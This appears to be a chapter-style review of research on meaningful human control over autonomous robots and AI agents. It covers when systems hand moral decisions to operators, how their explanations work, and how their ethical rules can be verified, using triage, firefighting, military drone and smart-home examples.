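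With a system that *advises*, the operator still has to spot the moral choice, but she doesn't have to follow the whole task, because the system explains the situation when she steps in. Van der Waa and colleagues imagine a surgeon who interrupts a surgical robot to treat a complication. The robot points out that the treatment could leave the patient with a quality of life he had said he did not want. The surgeon can then weigh the conflict instead of acting on instinct. But the explanation may also bias her, which would make it less clear whose decision it was.

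A system that *hands over sensitive cases* also has to detect them. The operator can do other work until the system calls her, explains what is at stake and helps her decide. However, some operators may not have time to take in an explanation, such as a surgeon whose patient is bleeding. And if the system fails to recognise a moral choice, the operator cannot intervene, because she is not watching.

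Finally, the system may *decide under supervision*, or with no supervision during the task. People state their values beforehand, engineers build these values into the system, and the system then recognises and makes moral choices by itself. In 2020, van der Waa and colleagues thought engineers could not yet do this effectively. They also found it hard to say when people should restate their values, since these change.

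*Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2024) describes a robot that would hand over the choices it classifies as morally sensitive and make the rest itself. The operator would keep watching and could change either allocation at any time, so she would act as a second detector. If the robot wrongly keeps a sensitive choice, she scores a *hit* by taking it back and a *miss* by leaving it with the robot. Taking back an ordinary choice is a *false alarm*. Her *hit rate* is hits divided by hits plus misses. Suppose the robot wrongly keeps 20 sensitive choices, and she takes back 15 of them along with 15 ordinary ones. Her hit rate is 75%, although only half of her interventions were necessary.

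The researchers discussed these measures with five experts on meaningful human control. All five thought that misses due to an overloaded operator indicate a lack of control. Two argued that the hit rate matters for control but false alarms hardly do, because an operator who intervenes needlessly has still kept the responsibility. That seems right for a single choice, but over a whole mission needless interventions use up attention the operator needs for later choices, so many of them would eventually cause misses.

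### Control in simulated triage

In *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming*, Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) used a computer simulation of hospital triage during a pandemic to compare the three main ways of dividing decisions between a person and a software agent. Van der Waa and colleagues had tried the same arrangements with health professionals, but the 21 participants in this study had no medical background. Each participant first sorted 16 patients alone, then sorted three more groups of 16 with an agent that advised them, shared the patients with them, or decided on its own after they had stated their values. The hospital had three intensive care beds and six ward beds, and all other patients had to go home for treatment.

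The researchers divided control into three components:

- *Subjective control* is the participant's own sense of being in control, which they measured with questionnaires.
- *Normative control* is the ability to make the team follow official guidelines. An ambulance nurse with over 20 years of experience judged which decisions complied.
- *Moral control* is the ability to make the team follow the participant's own values. Participants said beforehand whether age, gender, marital status and profession should affect a patient's priority, and the researchers checked the decisions against these answers.

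Across all conditions, about 54% of decisions followed the guidelines. Compliance was highest when participants and the agent shared the patients, and second highest when the agent advised. When the agent decided everything, compliance was not reliably higher than when participants worked alone. According to the simulation's simple health model, most patients survived when the agent advised or shared the work.

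The results for the other two components were much weaker. The abstract states that participants "were able to exercise more control" when the agent advised or shared the work, but their ratings of their own control did not differ reliably between the arrangements. They did report a lighter moral burden when the agent decided everything. That could be a welcome relief, or it could mean they no longer treated the decisions as theirs. The measure of moral control failed. Scores were close to zero even when participants worked alone and could apply their values freely. The researchers concluded that a few abstract questions had not captured those values.

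Guideline compliance is also an imperfect sign of control. The nurse judged each patient separately, without knowing how many beds were left. A participant could have deliberately broken the guidelines for a good reason, such as sending a very ill but otherwise fit patient to the ward to save an intensive care bed for someone sicker. A team can also comply by coincidence. The study therefore supports sharing the work to improve laypeople's decisions in this simulation, but it is weaker evidence about who controlled those decisions.

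#### Handing over near ties

When the agent shared the work, it had to choose which patients to give back to the participant. It calculated a triage score for each patient. Mild, moderate and severe symptoms counted as 1, 2 and 3 points. Fitness, age, gender, marital status and profession each received a value between −1 and +1, and the agent added the average of these five values to the symptom points. A score of 3 or more meant intensive care, 2 to 3 meant the ward, and less than 2 meant treatment at home. If several patients had scores within 0.5 of each other, the agent handed them over. When a shortage of beds forced it to give a patient less care than the score called for, it alerted the participant, who could take the patient back.

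This agent in effect treats a near tie as a sign of a moral choice, which works only if the score reflects what matters. Suppose a participant has said that women and married parents should have priority. Two patients have moderate symptoms, and their fitness, age and profession add nothing to their scores. The married mother gets 2 + 2/5 = 2.4 and a bed on the ward, and the single man gets 2 − 2/5 = 1.6 and goes home. The scores are 0.8 apart, too far for a near tie, so the agent decides without handing the case to a human. It has chosen between two equally ill people by gender and marital status, the kind of choice many people would want a human to see. The participant's answers led to this result, but she gave them in general terms and may not have pictured these two patients.

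### The moral sensitivity score

The firefighting robots that Verhagen and colleagues tested in 2025 estimate how much moral weight people would give a situation, rather than checking whether two options are nearly tied.

To build the estimate, the researchers first asked expert firefighters in Rotterdam which facts matter most in four situations:

1. whether the robot should keep searching for victims or switch to fighting the fire;
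2. whether it should extinguish or evacuate first when it finds someone with mild injuries in a burning office;
3. whether to send in firefighters to locate the source of the fire;
4. whether to send in firefighters to rescue someone with critical injuries.

They then described two versions of each situation to 54 people, who rated its moral sensitivity from 0 to 6. The raters also said which changes in the facts would have made their ratings much higher or lower. Each person gave eight ratings, for a total of 432, so most of the study's 1,153 data points apparently came from the answers about changed facts.

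For each situation, the researchers fitted a linear regression, which finds the starting value and the weights that bring a weighted sum of the facts as close as possible to people's ratings. They left out how long the fire had been burning because it made no statistically significant difference. The formula for extinguishing or evacuating first is

*M* = 2.20 + 0.31*V* − 0.41*N* − 2.22*S* + 1.73*U*.

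*M* is the moral sensitivity score and *V* is the number of victims. *N* is 1 if smoke spreads at normal speed, *S* is 1 if it spreads slowly, and *U* is 1 if nobody has found the source of the fire. Each of these three is otherwise 0, so fast smoke and a known source add nothing. With three victims, fast smoke and an unknown source, the score is 2.20 + 0.93 + 1.73 = 4.86.

A robot hands over the decision if the score is above its threshold. Of the two robots in the experiment, one had a threshold of 3.5 and would hand over this decision, while the other had a threshold of 5.0 and would decide alone. The raters had also said, on a scale from −3 to +3, how comfortable they would be if the robot made each decision, and a further regression showed that their comfort turned negative at a score of 4.2. The second robot therefore makes a decision that the raters would, on average, have been uncomfortable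 leaving to it. The researchers wanted this contrast, so they chose thresholds about equally far above and below 4.2.

The formula gives these results for other cases:

| Victims | Smoke | Source | Score | Threshold 3.5 | Threshold 4.2 | Threshold 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Slow | Known | 0.29 | Robot | Robot | Robot |
| 4 | Fast | Known | 3.44 | Robot | Robot | Robot |
| 1 | Normal | Unknown | 3.83 | Operator | Robot | Robot |
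| 1 | Fast | Unknown | 4.24 | Operator | Operator | Robot |
| 3 | Fast | Unknown | 4.86 | Operator | Operator | Robot |
| 4 | Fast | Unknown | 5.17 | Operator | Operator | Operator |

An unknown source raises the score by more than five additional victims would. If the robot finds the source while four people are in a burning office and smoke is spreading fast, the score falls from 5.17 to 3.44, and even the more cautious robot stops asking. This makes more sense if the score reflects when firefighters face a hard choice rather than how much lives matter. The survey told raters that the general guideline is to extinguish first and then rescue, but that evacuating first might be necessary when the source is unknown and smoke spreads fast. Those two conditions therefore mark the cases in which the guideline is in doubt, and the survey may also have taught raters to treat them as important.

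Some of the weights are less certain than their two decimal places suggest. The survey described buildings with one or three people inside, so a score for four is an extrapolation. It described only normal and fast smoke, and the large weight for slow smoke apparently comes from changes that raters proposed. Slow smoke is an easy answer for raters asked what would make a fire much less sensitive, which may exaggerate its effect. In the formula for sending firefighters to locate the source, one known victim adds 3.76 to the score but several victims add only 3.26. Few people would defend that difference as a moral principle, and it may be noise.

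For a victim with critical injuries, the rescue score starts at 6.47 and falls by 0.050 for every minute that the building is expected to stand. It is also lower if the temperature is below the safety threshold or the victim is close to the source. In a dangerously hot building with 30 minutes left and a victim far from the source, the score is 4.97, so the robot with a threshold of 5.0 would decide alone whether firefighters should risk their lives. A minute later, the score would be 5.02 and the robot would hand over the same decision. Every cut-off produces cases like this, but an operator who did not know about it could assume that little was at stake when the robot decided alone.

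### Computing the feature contributions

One group of participants also saw how much each fact had contributed to the score. SHAP, the method used to calculate these contributions, compares the situation with an average one. If the facts vary independently and the formula is linear, a fact's contribution is its weight multiplied by the difference between its value and its average value.

As an invented example, suppose that situations involve two victims on average, that the three smoke speeds are equally common, and that the source is unknown 60% of the time. The average score is then 2.20 + 0.62 − 0.41/3 − 2.22/3 + 1.04, or about 2.98. The contributions for three victims, fast smoke and an unknown source are:

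| Fact | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Three victims | 0.31 × (3 − 2) | +0.31 |
| Fast smoke | 0 − (−0.41 − 2.22)/3 | +0.88 |
| Unknown source | 1.73 × (1 − 0.6) | +0.69 |

Adding these to 2.98 gives 4.86 again.

Finding the source would lower the score to 3.13, while slowing the smoke to normal speed would lower it only to 4.45. An operator looking at a bar chart might think a change in the smoke would lower the score most, because fast smoke has the largest contribution here and so would have the longest bar. But the length of a bar depends on how unusual the present fact is as well as how much weight it carries. An operator who wants to know what would make the robot keep the decision needs a contrastive explanation, such as "If the source were known, the robot would decide."

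The calculation is more complicated when facts tend to occur together. Suppose the source is unknown in 80% of fires with fast smoke. Learning that smoke is spreading fast then makes an unknown source more likely, so if the method starts with the smoke, it assigns 1.22 to the smoke and only 0.35 to the source. Starting with the source gives a different split. SHAP averages the results over every possible order. The contributions still add up to the same score, but the length of each bar depends partly on how often the facts have occurred together in the past.

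The score and the threshold fully determine whether the robot hands over the decision, so the contributions faithfully explain the score behind that step, but not the robot's own choice between evacuating and extinguishing.

### The firefighting experiment

Verhagen and colleagues had each of their 72 participants supervise both robots, one after the other, in simulated buildings with 14 offices, displayed as flat grids on a laptop screen. Each mission lasted up to 15 minutes. Both robots always showed the participant the options, who would decide and the score. One group saw nothing more, another also saw the feature contributions, and a third saw the likely good and bad consequences of each option.

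The researchers measured meaningful human control using five scores from 0 to 1: how able participants felt to exercise control, how much they knew about the situation, how well they understood the robot, whether they intervened correctly, and how they saw their moral responsibility. The lowest score became the overall score. Someone with 0.9 on four and 0.4 on the fifth would get 0.4, because good understanding cannot make up for being unable to intervene.

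| Measure | Robot with threshold 3.5 | Robot with threshold 5.0 | Effect of explanation type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral trust (0 to 7) | 5.81 | 5.44 | None found |
| Capacity trust (0 to 7) | 5.92 | 5.65, not a reliable difference | None found |
| Stated agreement with who decides | Higher | Lower | None found |
| Share of the robot's allocations left unchanged | Higher | Lower | Lower with consequences |
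| Meaningful human control | 50.6% | 46.9% | None found |

Participants trusted the less autonomous robot more as a moral agent, agreed with it more and, by this measure, had more control over it. But the differences in trust and control were small. The less autonomous robot handed over 70.62% of decisions and the other 18.58%, yet their control scores differed by less than four percentage points. Understanding was the most common weak point and set the overall score in 39% of cases. Handing over more decisions does not by itself help an operator understand a robot.

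Thirty-eight participants (52.78%) noticed the difference between the robots. Of these, 22 preferred the less autonomous one, 11 preferred the other and 5 had no preference. The researchers conclude that people would rather be more involved than have more autonomous machines. Most of their results fit this conclusion, but only about half of the sample gave direct evidence about preference, and 42% of those participants did not prefer the less autonomous robot. Few participants can have felt that the second robot was failing, because most missions ended with every victim rescued.

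#### What showing consequences changed

Participants who saw likely consequences did not have more control than the others, although the researchers had predicted they would. Their trust did not differ either, but they did take back more decisions. The effect was weak overall, with a Cramér's V of 0.086, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. With the more autonomous robot, as would be expected, participants who saw consequences took back a growing share of decisions once the score rose above about 4.1, while the share stayed flat in the other two groups. An operator can probably see why a decision is serious more directly from a message about falling debris than from a score of 4.5.

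This may have improved one part of control while weakening another. Incorrect intervention set the overall score in 4% of cases with consequences, compared with 10% for feature contributions and 16% for the score alone. But the felt ability to exercise control, which includes time pressure, was the weakest part in 24% of cases, compared with about 17% and 16% respectively. Taking back decisions adds work, so people who do it more often may feel less in control of the task.

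The paper also concludes that people "take on greater moral responsibility" when they see consequences. In interviews, five participants who saw consequences mentioned human control and responsibility as reasons for taking decisions back, compared with four who saw feature contributions and none who saw only the score. But the experiment mainly recorded that people pressed the button more often, which they may have done because they felt responsible for the decision or simply because the screen had just mentioned a blocked exit.

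#### How far the results reach

The researchers recruited the 72 participants from their university and personal contacts. Of these, 68 were under 35 and 67 had at least a bachelor's degree. Firefighters have training and habits that these participants lacked, and might respond quite differently to the same messages. A grid on a laptop also doesn't reproduce the noise, the fear and the other people on the radio in a real fire.

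The researchers who wrote the consequence messages had also programmed the falling iron and the spreading fire, so they knew what would happen. A real robot would have to forecast such events and would often be wrong. Designers therefore can't tell from this experiment whether messages based on poor forecasts would lead people to intervene more wisely or only more often.

The measure of correct intervention is also flawed because it treats the raters' average comfort as the right answer. With the more autonomous robot, participants got credit for taking back decisions scored between 4.2 and 5.0 and lost credit for taking back less sensitive ones. A participant who took back a decision scored 4.0 because she disagreed with the raters would have seemed to have less control, even if she had thought about it more carefully than they had.

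### What the score leaves out

The most basic gap is that the robots calculate a score only in the four situations on their list. Choosing which office to search next is not one of them, so the robots never hand that choice over, even though it can determine who survives. An operator who relied on hand-overs would not learn that the robots had made a moral choice.

In the four situations, the score counts only the facts in its formula. The simulated victims include older and younger people, but none of the formulas counts age. They also leave out a child calling from the next room, a victim who cannot walk or a firefighter who is already exhausted. Even if a robot's cameras record such a fact, the score doesn't change. The robot can also misjudge a fact that the formula does include. If it mistakes fast smoke for slow smoke in the case with three victims, the score drops from 4.86 to 2.64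 and neither robot hands over the choice.

Asking more experts would help to find missing facts, but a regression can still discard important ones. Suppose half of the raters think a victim's old age makes a decision one point more sensitive, and the other half think it makes the decision one point less sensitive. The average effect is zero, so a researcher who keeps only significant predictors would drop age from the formula. Yet strong disagreement about a fact is a good reason to involve a human. A designer could account for this disagreement by also modelling how widely the ratings differ, and having the robot hand over the decision when either the spread or the average is high.

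A high score also doesn't mean that the choice is difficult. If three people are in a room that is about to collapse, the situation is extremely serious, but everyone may agree on what to do. Handing the choice over would then take time and gain little beyond having a human make the decision. The triage agent's test for near ties has the opposite weakness, since it can hand over a choice between two patients who would both go home whichever was treated first. The robot could combine the two signals and hand over mainly when the stakes are high and the options are close. For choices that are serious but clear, it could send an alert and carry on unless the operator objects.

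#### The judgement in the threshold

Even a perfect estimate of what people think would not determine when the robot should ask the operator. Someone has to choose a threshold, and this is a moral judgement about how many grave decisions a machine may make to save the operator's time. Data about people's comfort can inform that judgement but cannot settle it. A comfort rating of −1 may mean that people doubt the robot's competence, in which case their discomfort could fade as the robot improves, or that they think no machine should make such a decision, however good it is.

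The figure of 4.2 is also an average, so many individual raters will be on the negative side at the point where average comfort is zero. Verhagen and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold is subjective and that there is no absolute truth about when a system should hand over. They argue that human judgements are still a better basis than an arbitrary number, which is reasonable. But the raters were answering a survey about an imaginary fire and, unlike a person in a burning office, did not have to live with the result.

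One expert in a focus group for Verhagen and colleagues' earlier study objected to setting a minimum score for sufficient human control, because "a threshold is a way of automating the decision". A threshold for handing over a choice also automates a decision. A robot that works independently still needs one, but a fire brigade can set the number openly, make a named person answerable for it, and, after each mission, check the decisions the robot did not hand over. The check should include choices that scored well below the threshold, because missing facts probably kept some of those scores too low.

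### AI agents that stop to ask

AI agents based on language models can run programs, send messages and edit files for a user, and nobody can list in advance all the situations they will meet. Their developers therefore tend to give them general instructions about when to ask. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. Under the October 2025 version, a model should consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intentions and goals, and ask clarifying questions "as appropriate" (OpenAI, 2025). But OpenAI does not want constant questions. According to *Our approach to the Model Spec*, an agent should fill in missing details by itself while carefully controlling its side effects in the real world.

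An agent that asks when it is unsure what the user wants may not ask when a choice is morally serious. Suppose a clinic manager tells an agent to cancel all of Friday's appointments. The instruction is clear, but one of the patients may urgently need treatment. The rule about side effects could lead the agent to stop and ask, if it recognises the missed treatment as a side effect worth checking. In principle, a language model can respond to such a fact even though nobody put it on a list, which the firefighting formula cannot do. But the clinic manager cannot work out beforehand when the agent will ask, whereas an operator with a published formula and a threshold of 3.5 could. The model might also fail to follow a written instruction. To find out how often an agent fails to hand over a choice when it should, testers would need cases in which people have already agreed that it should ask.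 They would also have to count its unnecessary questions.

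## Explanations from rule-based ethical designs

A top-down design has an advantage when an operator asks for reasons, because people wrote down its principles before the system made any choice. To explain a decision, the system must identify the principles that determined it and put them into words. One early attempt came from military robotics.

### Arkin's governor and responsibility advisor

*An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) describes software that checks every lethal action by an armed drone before the command reaches its weapons. The name comes from the steam engine governor, which keeps the engine within safe limits.

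The software checks a list of constraints taken from the laws of war and the rules for the mission. Each constraint is either a prohibition or an obligation, and contains a logical formula that the software evaluates and an English description for the operator. The drone may fire only if no prohibition applies and at least one obligation does. The software then looks for the weapon and aiming point that would do the least collateral damage. It blocks the attack if even that damage is too great for the target's importance.

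In one simulated test, the drone finds enemy fighters at a funeral in a cemetery, inside a zone where it may attack. The governor blocks the attack because a constraint prohibits attacking targets close to a cultural landmark, and it reports that constraint to the operator.

She may still misunderstand the rule. The English description forbids attacks on cultural property, but the formula forbids attacks on any identified target *near* such property. An operator who read only the description might expect the drone to fire at fighters standing just outside the cemetery wall. People wrote both versions by hand, and the software does not check that they match.

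*Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes a companion system, called a responsibility advisor, that gives operators the rules before a mission. The operator enters the date of her last training and selects a mission. She then reads each obligation in plain text, ticks a box to accept it, and sees related cases from the news. Next, the system shows her any prohibitions that have changed since her training. Finally, she types her name to accept responsibility for the mission.

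Arkin and colleagues also designed a way to override the governor. An operator acting alone can immediately stop the drone from firing. To make it fire against a prohibition, she needs a second person, ideally her immediate superior, and must first read and check off every constraint she is about to violate. The system then notifies higher authorities. The researchers add that it may be wiser to leave out the option to fire against a prohibition.

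Under their formula, an override reverses whatever the governor has decided. If an operator's order to stop remained active while the governor switched from permitting fire to forbidding it, the order would become permission to fire, unless the check for a second person prevented this.

The researchers built only part of the advisor. In their feasibility test, an experimenter posing as an inexperienced user confirmed that the software retrieved the right obligations and prohibitions for two missions. The test didn't show whether a soldier who ticked the boxes would understand the rules or follow them more often, which the researchers left to later experiments.

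Arkin told the technology writer Paul Hyman that he had submitted the project, received little or no feedback, and did not know whether the US Defense Department would use it. In an interview with Robohub, he described a version for health care, an "intervening Ethical Governor" that helps manage the relationship between a patient and a caregiver. Other researchers took up the idea of a separate component that checks a robot's options, and some tried to prove that it works.

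### Checking a plan against three principles

Arkin's governor judges one act at a time. A robot that plans several steps ahead needs a way to judge the whole plan, which may be wrong for more than one reason. *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (Krarup, Lindner and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that checks a plan against an ethical principle and computes the reasons for the verdict.

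People first give every action and every fact a number, which is positive if it is morally good, negative if it is bad and zero if it is neutral. The method can then apply any of three principles:

- **No bad act.** A plan passes if none of its actions has a negative value. The researchers call this deontology.
- **Best reachable outcome.** The values of all the facts that hold at the end of the plan are added up. The plan passes if no other state that the robot could reach has a higher total. This is a form of utilitarianism.
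- **Cause no harm.** A plan passes unless a bad fact holds at the end and one of the plan's actions had that fact as an effect.

#### Finding all the reasons

Suppose a plan consists of three actions, *a*₁, *a*₂ and *a*₃, of which the first is good and the other two are bad. For example, a rescue robot might carry a man out of a building, lie to him about his colleague and lock the door behind them. According to the first principle, the plan is permissible only if this formula is true:

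not Bad(*a*₁) and not Bad(*a*₂) and not Bad(*a*₃).

The method first lists the smallest sets of facts that would make the formula false. There are three, because any one bad action would be enough. It then removes the sets that do not hold in this case. The first action is good, which leaves {Bad(*a*₂)} and {Bad(*a*₃)}. Each is a *sufficient reason*, since it forbids the plan by itself.

However, neither the lie nor the locked door is necessary for the verdict, because the plan would still be forbidden if only one of them were removed. To find out what has to change, the method finds the smallest set that contains at least one member of every sufficient reason. Here that set is {Bad(*a*₂), Bad(*a*₃)}, which Krarup and colleagues call the *necessary reasons*. An operator needs to know about both, because if the robot told her only about the lie, she might remove it and be surprised that the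 robot still refused.

#### The trolley example

Krarup and colleagues illustrate the three principles with the trolley problem. A train is heading for five people on the track. A conductor can do nothing or pull a lever to send the train down another track, where it will kill one person.

The researchers assign −5 to the deaths of the five people and +5 to their survival. They assign −1 to the death of the one person and +1 to that person's survival. Pulling the lever and refraining are both worth 0 in themselves. Pulling the lever therefore has a total value of 5 − 1 = +4, and refraining has a total value of −5 + 1 = −4.

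| Principle | Pull the lever | Refrain | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bad act | Permitted | Permitted | Both actions have a value of 0. |
| Best reachable outcome | Permitted | Forbidden | +4 is higher than −4. |
| Cause no harm | Forbidden | Permitted | One death is an effect of pulling. The five deaths are not listed as an effect of refraining. |

The last row depends on how the author wrote the model. The five people are already going to die when the problem starts, and the model lists no harmful effect for refraining. If the author had listed the five deaths as an effect, the harm principle would have forbidden both options. Philosophers disagree about whether letting someone die counts as causing the death. In this system, the model's author settles the question by choosing which effects to list, and the operator sees only the conclusion that the conductor did not cause the five deaths.

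#### Answering "why this instead of that?"

The method can also produce contrastive explanations. Suppose the planning system follows the harm principle and advises the conductor to refrain. He doesn't understand why it would let five people die, so the exchange goes as follows:

1. The conductor asks why the system refrained instead of pulling the lever, and selects the principle he wants to understand, in this case the harm principle.
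2. The system changes the planning problem so that any solution must include pulling the lever and satisfy the harm principle.
3. The planner looks for a solution. There is none, so the system drops the harm principle and finds a plan that simply pulls the lever.
4. The system computes the reasons for its verdict on each plan.
5. It presents the two plans side by side. Refraining is permissible because the conductor does not cause the five deaths, and pulling is impermissible because he would cause the one death.
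6. The conductor can ask again, with the same principle or a different one.

The system makes a plan satisfy a principle by changing the problem the planner has to solve. For the first principle, it removes every bad action from the robot's options. For the second, it makes the best reachable state the goal. For the third, it adds a marker for each bad fact to record whether one of the robot's actions produced that fact, and it rules out any plan that ends with both the fact and its marker.

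In the researchers' example, the conductor then asks the same question under the outcome principle. The system replies that refraining is permissible under the harm principle, and that pulling is permissible under the outcome principle because saving five lives is better than saving one. The conductor pulls the lever. Both statements are true, but each is based on a different principle, and the conductor never learns that the outcome principle forbids refraining. He could keep switching principles until one permits what he already wanted to do. An operator may be entitled to choose the principle, since she is responsible for the result, but the record should then show that she chose it.

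### Testing the explanations on people

Krarup and colleagues tested their explanations in an online study with written scenarios. They recruited 300 people and excluded those who took less than 3 minutes or more than 30, which left 245. Each participant read the trolley problem and a robot's judgement of it. The judgement had six versions, because the robot followed one of the three principles and its explanation either mentioned the alternative or did not.

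Participants then read about a man on a bridge who can save five people from a trolley only by pushing someone onto the track. They rated how likely the robot was to judge that pushing was ethical, that not pushing was ethical, that both were, or that neither was.

People who had read the explanation based on outcomes thought the robot was more likely to approve of pushing than people who had read either of the other explanations. Both they and the "no bad act" group had read that pulling the lever was permissible, so the difference between these two groups' predictions must have come from the reason given rather than the verdict. This difference was highly significant whether or not the explanation mentioned the alternative (*p* < 0.0001).

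Mentioning the alternative made no statistically significant difference. The two closest results had *p*-values of 0.065 and 0.07, so the paper's statement that contrastive explanations are more effective in some circumstances is stronger than its data support. One of these results was also in the wrong direction. People who read the contrastive "no bad act" explanation were somewhat more likely to expect the robot to reject both options on the bridge, even though the explanation said that doing nothing is not inherently bad. A robot with this principle should allow the man to refrain.

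The study shows that people's predictions depend on the reason they read. Because every group received an explanation, it does not show how much better they predict than people who see only a verdict. It also used only one pair of famous dilemmas, and no participant was supervising a robot.

The participants may also have relied on an assumption missing from the explanation. They read that "pulling a lever is not inherently bad" and had to guess that pushing a man off a bridge is inherently bad. Most people would guess this, but a designer could have given pushing a value of 0. The robot would then have permitted the push, and its explanation for pulling the lever would have been the same.

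### Why these explanations are faithful

The explanations are faithful because the system computes them from the formula that gave the verdict. If a designer changes the value of *a*₂ from bad to neutral, the system stops listing the lie as a reason against the plan, and the locked door is the only reason left. If she makes both actions neutral, the plan becomes permissible. The stated reasons must change whenever the grounds for the verdict change, which would not be guaranteed if someone had written the messages separately.

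Baum and colleagues had a similar aim for the hospital robot that must choose between patients and its battery. They proposed using formal argumentation, a logic of arguments and counterarguments, both to make the robot's decisions and to explain them. The explanation would then be part of the reasoning and would not need to be reconstructed afterwards.

However, an explanation can be faithful to the verdict without being faithful to the robot's choice. The rule against bad acts permits the conductor either to pull the lever or to refrain. "Pulling is permissible because it is not inherently bad" therefore accurately explains the verdict, but not why the robot recommended pulling. The robot may have recommended it because its planner found that plan first. In such cases, the robot should also tell its operator that the rule permitted the alternative and how it chose between them.

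The explanation must also be based on the principle that the robot used. Krarup and colleagues let the user select a principle, which is useful for exploring a decision. But if a robot had planned under the harm principle, an explanation based on outcomes would justify the plan with reasons that the robot did not use.

Finally, the formula takes the facts as given. If a camera fails to detect the person on the side track, the system will report that pulling the lever harms nobody. When a learned component supplies one of the facts, the written rules also cannot explain how that component produced its estimate.

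### Proving that a robot follows its rules

Even a perfectly faithful explanation covers only one decision. Rules written in logic are also well suited to formal verification, which can cover situations the operator has not seen. In one method, *model checking*, a program searches every possible run of a model of the system for one that breaks a stated requirement. Engineers can inspect any such run as a counterexample.

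Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, worked on verifying a governor that assesses a robot's options and removes the less ethical ones. But a governor that can only reject options cannot make a robot go and help someone. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *On Proactive, Transparent, and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, therefore built an ethical layer that also proposes actions.

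The layer simulates the outcome of each option and compares the outcomes first by how close the human would come to danger, then by how well the robot would carry out its orders, and then by the danger to the robot. This fixed order follows Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which the researchers used as a simple ethical code for testing despite the laws' well-known faults. A recorder logs the robot's information, the rule it applied and the result of each comparison.

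Bremner and colleagues tested the layer on two small humanoid robots in an arena of 3 by 2.5 metres. One robot played a human walking unknowingly towards a dangerous object. The other could go to either of two objects or to one of three points on the "human's" path. Only two of these five options kept the "human" far enough from danger. The robot chose the one that was safer for itself and blocked the path. The researchers could reconstruct why from the log. They report one demonstration of each experiment, which they describe as representative of several trials. This is evidence that the design can work, but not of how often it does.

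For the proof, the researchers checked only the component that makes the ethical decision, leaving out the simulation and the motors. They fed it every possible combination of comparison results and checked, for instance, whether obeying an order would ever lead it to endanger the human more than necessary. With two options, the model had 1,192 states and each proof took less than a minute. With three, the researchers gave up after a week. They succeeded only after adding assumptions that ruled out impossible combinations, and even then the model had about 1.7 million states and each proof took 64 to 76 hours.

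One failed proof shows why the assumptions were necessary. The researchers tried to prove that the robot would always select some option, but the checker found a counterexample. If the first option is better than the second, the second better than the third and the third better than the first, there is no best option, so the robot selects none. Distances in a real room cannot form such a circle, and the researchers excluded it. But if an assumption of this kind is false, the proof no longer covers the robot. They suggest monitoring the assumptions while the robot is working, so that the operator would also know when it has entered a situation that no proof covers.

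The proof also depends on how well the model matches the robot. Bremner and colleagues recall an earlier attempt in which engineers verified a robot's behaviour on a 5 by 5 grid and got probabilities very different from those in experiments. They acknowledge that nobody can prove a robot in an unpredictable world will always do the right thing, but say that with verification "we can show its actions are taken for the right reasons."

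The reasons a rule-based system gives for its choices are right only if its written code is right. To test that code, *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) recommends checking the system against situations where people agree on the right answer. Its example is an uncrewed aircraft that must make an emergency landing. The aircraft's rules give first priority to avoiding harm to people, followed by animals, the aircraft and property. Checking every combination of four possible landing sites confirmed, for instance, that the aircraft would land on a public road only if no empty field was available.

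### Where written rules fall short

#### Values typed in by hand

Dennis and Fisher also report a case in which reasonable-looking values produced a terrible decision. They were working on a smart home that could switch on the lights and tell people to evacuate. The system followed the *principle of double effect*, a doctrine, rooted in Catholic theology, about actions with both good and bad results. Among other things, it forbids using a bad result as a means to a good one.

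The designers gave people's safety a value of +10 and the lights being on a value of −1, because lights use electricity. Then they simulated a fire at night, when people could not see to leave unless the lights were on. Switching them on and evacuating would have had a total value of +9. But the principle forbade this plan because it used a bad thing, the lights being on, as a means to a good one, so the house did not evacuate anyone.

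One supposed benefit of top-down designs is that the people affected can read the values and approve them. Dennis and Fisher argue that this is not enough, because many people would have approved these values without noticing what followed from them, which the designers themselves had missed. Their team could not at first agree on a fix, but now leans towards treating electricity use as a separate effect of the lights, so that it would no longer be a step towards safety.

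A computed explanation would have been very helpful here. "Evacuation forbidden because it uses the lights, which are bad, to save people" is so absurd that anyone would see something is wrong. The explanation would also have to be complete. In the simplified model that Dennis and Fisher present, the house *intends* the lights to be on when it switches them on, and the principle also forbids intending anything bad. The plan therefore fails for two reasons, like the rescue robot's plan with two bad actions. A designer told only the first reason might have fixed that problem and left evacuation still forbidden.

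In most cases, though, the result is not absurd, and the operator has no reason to question the numbers. With the method of Krarup and colleagues, the operator can ask about a plan's actions and their order, but not why five deaths count as −5 or why an action counts as neutral. Bremner and colleagues had to choose what distance from danger counted as too close. They used 1.5 metres in most of their experiments but reduced it to 1 metre in the last one because the arena was small. An explanation that the human "was not in danger" would have meant something different at each distance.

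Designers should therefore record who chose each value and why, and let the operator read the record before a mission.

Baum and colleagues doubt that designers can solve the problem by choosing better numbers. Suppose their hospital robot has enough power to resuscitate the patient in front of it, but not to return to its charger afterwards. If it recharges now, it can expect to resuscitate two other patients later. Giving more weight to each life would not make the robot stay, because the two later patients' lives would also count for more. Yet at least some ethicists would want it to stay, and people who saw it leave would hardly trust it. Baum and colleagues therefore prefer explicit, ranked principles. A ranking is also easier to explain, since the robot can say "resuscitation comes before recharging" without any arithmetic. But someone still has to choose the ranking, and the robot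 cannot explain that choice either.

#### Rules that conflict or are silent

Some conflicts between rules are easy to explain. Arkin's drone is both obliged to attack the fighters in the cemetery and prohibited from doing so, and an operator can understand that prohibitions take priority. Conflicts are harder to explain when a single rule conflicts with itself. Bremner and colleagues mention a case in which two people are in danger and the robot can save only one. Asimov's first law forbids the robot to let either come to harm, and none of his laws indicates whom to save.

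The harm principle has a similar gap. If every available plan causes some harm, it forbids all of them. The system can explain each verdict faithfully, but the operator learns only that every plan is forbidden, which doesn't help her if she must act in the next minute. This would be a good time for the system to hand the decision over to her, with a list of the harm each plan would cause.

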